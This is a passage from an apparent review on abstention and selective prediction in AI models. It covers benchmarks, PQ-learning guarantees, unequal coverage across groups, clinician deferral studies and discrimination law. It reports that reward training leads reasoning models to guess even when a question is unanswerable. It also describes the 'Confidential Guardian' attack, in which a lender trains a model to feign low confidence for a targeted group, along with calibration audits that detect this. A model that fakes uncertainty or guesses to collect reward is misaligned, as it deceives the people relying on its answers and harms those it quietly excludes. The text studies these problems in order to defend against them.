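Sournac and colleagues' method trains confidence directly. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and these amounts determine both the probabilities and the confidence in them. Training penalises any change in the evidence between an image and its altered version. Averaged over clean and attacked images, accuracy was 71.8%, against 70.3% for the best existing method, and the average share of wrong answers was 6.5% against 7.7%. The main experiments used attacks designed to change the model's answer, so they don't show how well the method resists an attack on confidence alone.

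### Questions that have no answer

Language models also receive questions that nobody could answer as posed. For example, someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The right response is to point out the missing weight, and developers mostly rely on the model to do this in its written response, without using a threshold.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions lack necessary information, rest on a false premise, or concern matters that are unknown, subjective or too recent for the model. The datasets also include answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too readily. The researchers measured how often each of 20 language models abstained when it should have. A smaller language model judged the responses and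 was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason at length before answering made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, s1.1 (based on Qwen 2.5) and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy on answerable questions.

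Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible. If training rewards only correct final answers, a guess can never score worse than abstaining. Consistent with this, another model, Tülu 3, abstained less after a training stage that used such rewards. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse, although varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

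The comparison covers only two pairs of models, but more recent work cited in *PhantomBench* (2026) agrees with the finding in *AbstentionBench*. The type of reward may matter more than reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a gain from a different reward.

Larger reasoning models did better in a study by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five models math problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by removing a key fact, and told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems. They also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to detect unanswerable problems, and by the end of the reasoning it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. They then used the probe to monitor the reasoning and encourage the model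 to abstain when the problem seemed unanswerable.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | With monitoring | Accuracy on answerable problems, without / with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% / 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% / 61.6% |
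| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% / 65.0% |

These results are compatible with the finding about reasoning training, because Liu and colleagues compare reasoning models only with one another. They suggest that model size can help when the prompt explicitly offers abstention. The probe's success also shows that the models already contained much of the information needed to abstain.

A threshold on the confidence score might not use that information. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that judging whether an answer is correct and judging whether a question is answerable require different signals. Semantic entropy, for instance, would indicate high confidence if a false premise led the model to the same answer every time.

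The models in these two studies are well behind those of late 2026. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on factual questions among models that answered at least 45% correctly. This is encouraging, but a model that rarely makes false statements about facts may still fail to notice a missing premise.

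### What abstention can guarantee under shift

Despite these experimental results, abstention can in theory work on unfamiliar data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a framework called PQ learning. *P* is the distribution of the training data and *Q* is the distribution of the data met in use, which may differ from *P* in any way. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the framework to sequences of actions, such as driving.

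The learner needs labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled ones from *Q*. In the basic version, one of the learner's candidate rules must give the correct labels for both. Given enough examples, the learner can then abstain on very few cases from *P* while giving very few wrong answers on cases from *Q*.

It does this without a confidence score. The learner finds the candidate rules that fit all the labelled examples, answers with one of them, and abstains when any of a selected set of the others gives a different answer. Suppose that in the training X-rays every patient with fluid around the lung has a chest drain and nobody else does. A rule based on fluid and a rule based on drains both fit the examples. They give different answers for a patient who has fluid but no drain, so a learner that compares the two abstains.

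Checking every rule that fits could lead to far too much abstention, so the learner uses the unlabelled examples to choose a small set of checks. Goel and colleagues prove that about 1/ρ checks are enough to keep the average rate of missed disagreements below ρ, so a rate of 1% takes about 100 checks. If *K* checks and one further rule are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the probability that only the further rule disagrees with the chosen answer is at most 1/(*K* + 1). A game-theoretic argument extends the result from a randomly drawn rule to any rule that fits the training data, including the true one.

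The conditions exclude unanswerable questions, which have no correct label for a rule to give. They cover tampered inputs only if the true labels of those inputs still follow the same rule and the unlabelled sample includes inputs of that kind. Learning also takes more labelled examples when the correct answers are partly random. Goel and colleagues show that the number must then grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted rate of error and abstention, so halving ε would take about eight times as many.

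The guarantee can also greatly reduce coverage. Let *d* be the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. A learner that abstains on at most a fraction ε of cases from *P* may abstain on up to ε + *d* of cases from *Q*. With ε at 1% and *d* at 30%, that is up to 31% of new cases. If *P* and *Q* do not overlap, *d* is 1 and the learner may have to abstain on every case from *Q*, because no amount of labelled data from *P* determines the right answers there. To get reliable answers on *Q*, the operator would have to label some of the new cases or make stronger assumptions about how *P* and *Q* are related.

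## What happens to the cases the model declines

When a model declines a case, a person usually decides it instead, often later than the model would have. Selective accuracy does not count these decisions. The effect of abstention on someone therefore depends on how often the model declines cases like theirs and how well people decide the cases it passes on.

### Which groups the model declines

A model can decline cases from some groups much more often than others, even with one threshold for everyone. In the earlier two-group example, it answered 70% of the large group's cases and 38% of the small group's. Sahoo and colleagues measured this effect in three vision-language models: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and SigLIP, a similar model. They chose thresholds on separate images so that each model would answer about 80% of cases. They computed the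 coverage gap as overall coverage minus coverage in the group the model answered least often. The table gives this gap in percentage points for two confidence scores.

| Dataset and model | Difference between the two highest logits | Highest logit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 | 6.4 |
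| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 | 5.3 |

In the worst case, LAION CLIP answered 82% of all Waterbirds images but only 60% of those in its least-covered group. The backgrounds explain much of this gap. When Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird onto new backgrounds, switching between land and water changed the first score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Even among images the models classified correctly, birds on unusual backgrounds tended to score lower, so some of the extra images the models declined were ones they would have got right.

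Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. They also relate the size of the shortfall to the ranking. Let π be a group's share of all cases, and let *A* be the probability that a random member of the group has a higher score than a random non-member. Averaged over all levels of coverage,

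overall coverage − the group's coverage = (1 − π)(½ − *A*).

If a group makes up 10% of cases and its members outrank non-members in confidence 30% of the time, its coverage averages 18 percentage points below overall coverage.

An operator can always narrow the coverage gap between groups by adding random noise to the score, because a purely random score would make the model decline cases from every group equally often. But noise also makes the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a new score is worth adopting only if it gives a lower error rate than added noise would at the same coverage gap. On Waterbirds, the highest logit raised the overall error rate but left it 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than noise would have. On NICO++, it did worse than noise for OpenAI CLIP and about as well for the other two models. The groups in both datasets are backgrounds and photographic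 contexts, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the gaps between groups of people.

### Capping each group's error rate

Equal coverage may not be the right goal. If a model is less accurate for one group, answering the same share of cases from every group exposes that group's members to more errors. An operator could instead set the same maximum error rate for every group and let coverage differ.

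*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does this with nested groups, such as all questions at the top and easy, medium and hard questions below. For each group, the method uses labelled cases to find the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit with high statistical confidence. It compares a new case with the threshold for its narrowest group first, and tries the broader group's threshold if the case falls short. The broader threshold therefore applies only to cases that fell short in the narrower groups. These tend to be harder, so the method sets that threshold using labelled cases that also fell short there.

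Small groups are a problem for any method of this kind. Even if the model makes no errors on a group's labelled cases, it must answer at least 29 of them before the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. For 95% confidence about five groups at once, the method requires 99% confidence for each, which raises the minimum to 44 cases per group.

Salem and colleagues tested three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,172 school science questions, with a 10% limit on the error rate. Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of questions with a single threshold, but its overall error rate exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. With group thresholds, it stayed within the limit in all 500 trials but answered only 47.8% of questions. Switching to group thresholds also reduced coverage from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma 3.

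Group thresholds are most useful when the mix of cases changes. When hard questions rose from a third of the data to half, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. A simpler version of the method, with one threshold per difficulty level, never exceeded it for either model.

Most of the group method's protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues lowered the single threshold's coverage to the same level, the single threshold kept the worst group within the limit about as reliably in five of six comparisons. The group method's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage from labelled data, whereas the single threshold's coverage was set using the group method's result. The groups were levels of difficulty, defined in most tests by the model's own confidence, so the method still needs testing on groups of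 people.

Salem and colleagues acknowledge that a group with a high error rate "will always receive lower participation" when every group has the same error limit. "Always" is slightly too strong, because coverage also depends on how well the score ranks cases within the group. But even with perfect ranking, a model with a 10% limit could answer every case in a group where its full-coverage accuracy is 90%, and at most two thirds of the cases in a group where it is 60%. A model that declines a whole group also satisfies the limit, since it makes no errors there.

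### How people handle deferred cases

Developers often estimate how well a model and a person will perform together by combining the model's answers on the cases it keeps with decisions people made on the other cases without AI. This assumes that people decide a case the same way whether or not a model has deferred it to them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients from a set of 45 real people hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly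 assigned the clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of misleading predictions.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They chose 28 of the 135, and about nine tenths of those 28 were wrong. No real confidence score could choose so well, so the study separates how people respond to abstention from how well a model abstains. The table covers only decisions about those 28 predictions.

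| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 28% | 44% | 21% |

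Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had first had to confirm that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the condition the AI had left out. Clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI but missed more real ones, which fits either explanation.

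The evidence for this shift is moderate. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, returned almost to its starting level, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have affected comparisons with them. Fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the shift, because it should also have increased unnecessary treatments.

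Experience with decision-support tools may matter a great deal. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in their practice, missed treatments rose by 2 points when the AI abstained, and accuracy was the same as without AI. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the other 181. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. Being a physician does not seem to explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

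*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which deferral improved people's decisions. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its predictions were right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both.

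Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Bondi and colleagues think the note may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and look harder. They did not measure how long people spent on each photograph, and they doubt the result would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

A difference in design could explain the two experiments' results. Bondi and colleagues' participants made one decision per photograph, so the note could only mean that the whole case was hard. The clinicians made three decisions per patient and often saw predictions for some conditions but not others, which made it easier to infer something from a missing prediction. They rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder, but this did not make their decisions more accurate. An operator would therefore have to test deferral with the people who will use it and count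 each type of error separately.

### Warnings in place of abstention

Unequal coverage could also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses abstention under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which prohibits treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex (direct discrimination). Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership.

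Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a lender that uses a model to assess loan applications may have sparser or less reliable records on applicants from under-represented groups, which makes predictions about them more uncertain. The threshold then sends more of these applicants to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on the judgment of an individual loan officer. To justify this, the lender would have to show that manual review reduces mistakes and that no less discriminatory measure would achieve the same.

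The strength of such a claim depends on the lender. Manual review could benefit some applicants, for example if a loan officer knows something the records leave out. The same question arises in criminal sentencing, Sargeant and colleagues' other case, where judges normally decide without AI. They note that the effect of abstention then depends on how good the judge's unaided decisions are.

Public authorities also have a duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a public body that introduces abstention would need to check whose cases the model declines.

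Sargeant and colleagues list recalibration and group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives, and argue that neither sends people into a separate process. But any threshold that still triggers abstention seems to do so. A threshold set openly by race or sex might also count as direct discrimination, for which the Act allows almost no justification. That could stop organisations from applying error caps like those of Salem and colleagues to the groups that most need protection.

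They prefer instead to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the decision-maker keeps whatever information the prediction contains. They consider this easier to defend in law but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Reviewers might ignore the warning, or use it as a reason to reject someone the model favoured. Research they cite found that most people who overrule an algorithm do no better than chance or favour groups that are already better off. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score called COMPAS if five written warnings accompanied it, but critics doubted that warnings would stop judges from anchoring on the score.

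Bondi and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this proposal, because one of its four conditions combined the prediction with a deferral note. Their averages imply that adding the note to the prediction raised accuracy from about 56% to about 59%, while showing the note without the prediction raised it to 61.9%. People tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model, so they were easiest to sway when it was wrong. With no note, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

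The clinician study gives more mixed evidence, because it didn't test warnings. Showing misleading predictions without a warning raised the rate of unnecessary treatments from 40% to 55%, and a warning would have to prevent most of that rise to match abstention. Abstention would be easier to match on missed treatments, because clinicians missed as many when the AI abstained as when it misled them.

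Both experiments tested showing predictions under unfavorable conditions. The predictions were right half the time in one and about a tenth of the time in the other, so they were uninformative or misleading. A lender's uncertain predictions might be right 65% of the time, and seeing them could help a loan officer. Whether a warning is better than abstention therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy just below its threshold, which an operator can measure before choosing between them.

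### Refusal presented as caution

Even an institution that sets its threshold in good faith can cause the problems above, but a dishonest one could use abstention to avoid serving people it does not want. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for a chosen group of applicants. The model then abstains on them, and the lender puts them through a long, demanding review until many give up. Regulators see few outright rejections, and the lender can say it was being careful. The lender can do this through training because it controls the model, whereas outside attackers have to tamper with the model's inputs.

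The researchers showed that this can be done and that accuracy checks would miss it. On a set of loan records, they lowered the model's confidence for borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the total. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after. Accuracy for the targeted borrowers stayed at about 94%.

The manipulation is detectable in the model's calibration, because the model is right about the targeted people much more often than its confidence implies. The proposed audit runs the model on a reference dataset with known outcomes and measures the calibration error separately at each level of confidence, since an overall average could hide the problem. If the model is 60% confident but 94% accurate on 2% of applicants, the 34-point error adds less than one point to the average. In the loan experiment, the average calibration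 error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, while the error at the targeted level of confidence was 11 points.

Lenders may refuse to share their models, and an auditor cannot assume that the confidence scores they report are accurate. Rabanser and colleagues address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to a model, then proves that this model produced the scores and that its calibration error at every confidence level is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

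The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the people the institution targeted. As the researchers removed more of these people from the data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who does not know which group was targeted therefore needs broad data, preferably from a source other than the institution. Such data may be scarcest for under-represented groups.

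A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. Computing time also limits audits of large models. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model but about 333 seconds per image for a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, so a reference set of 1,000 images would take almost four days on the laptop they used.

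A model can also pass the audit while declining one group far more often than others, if it really is less accurate for that group.
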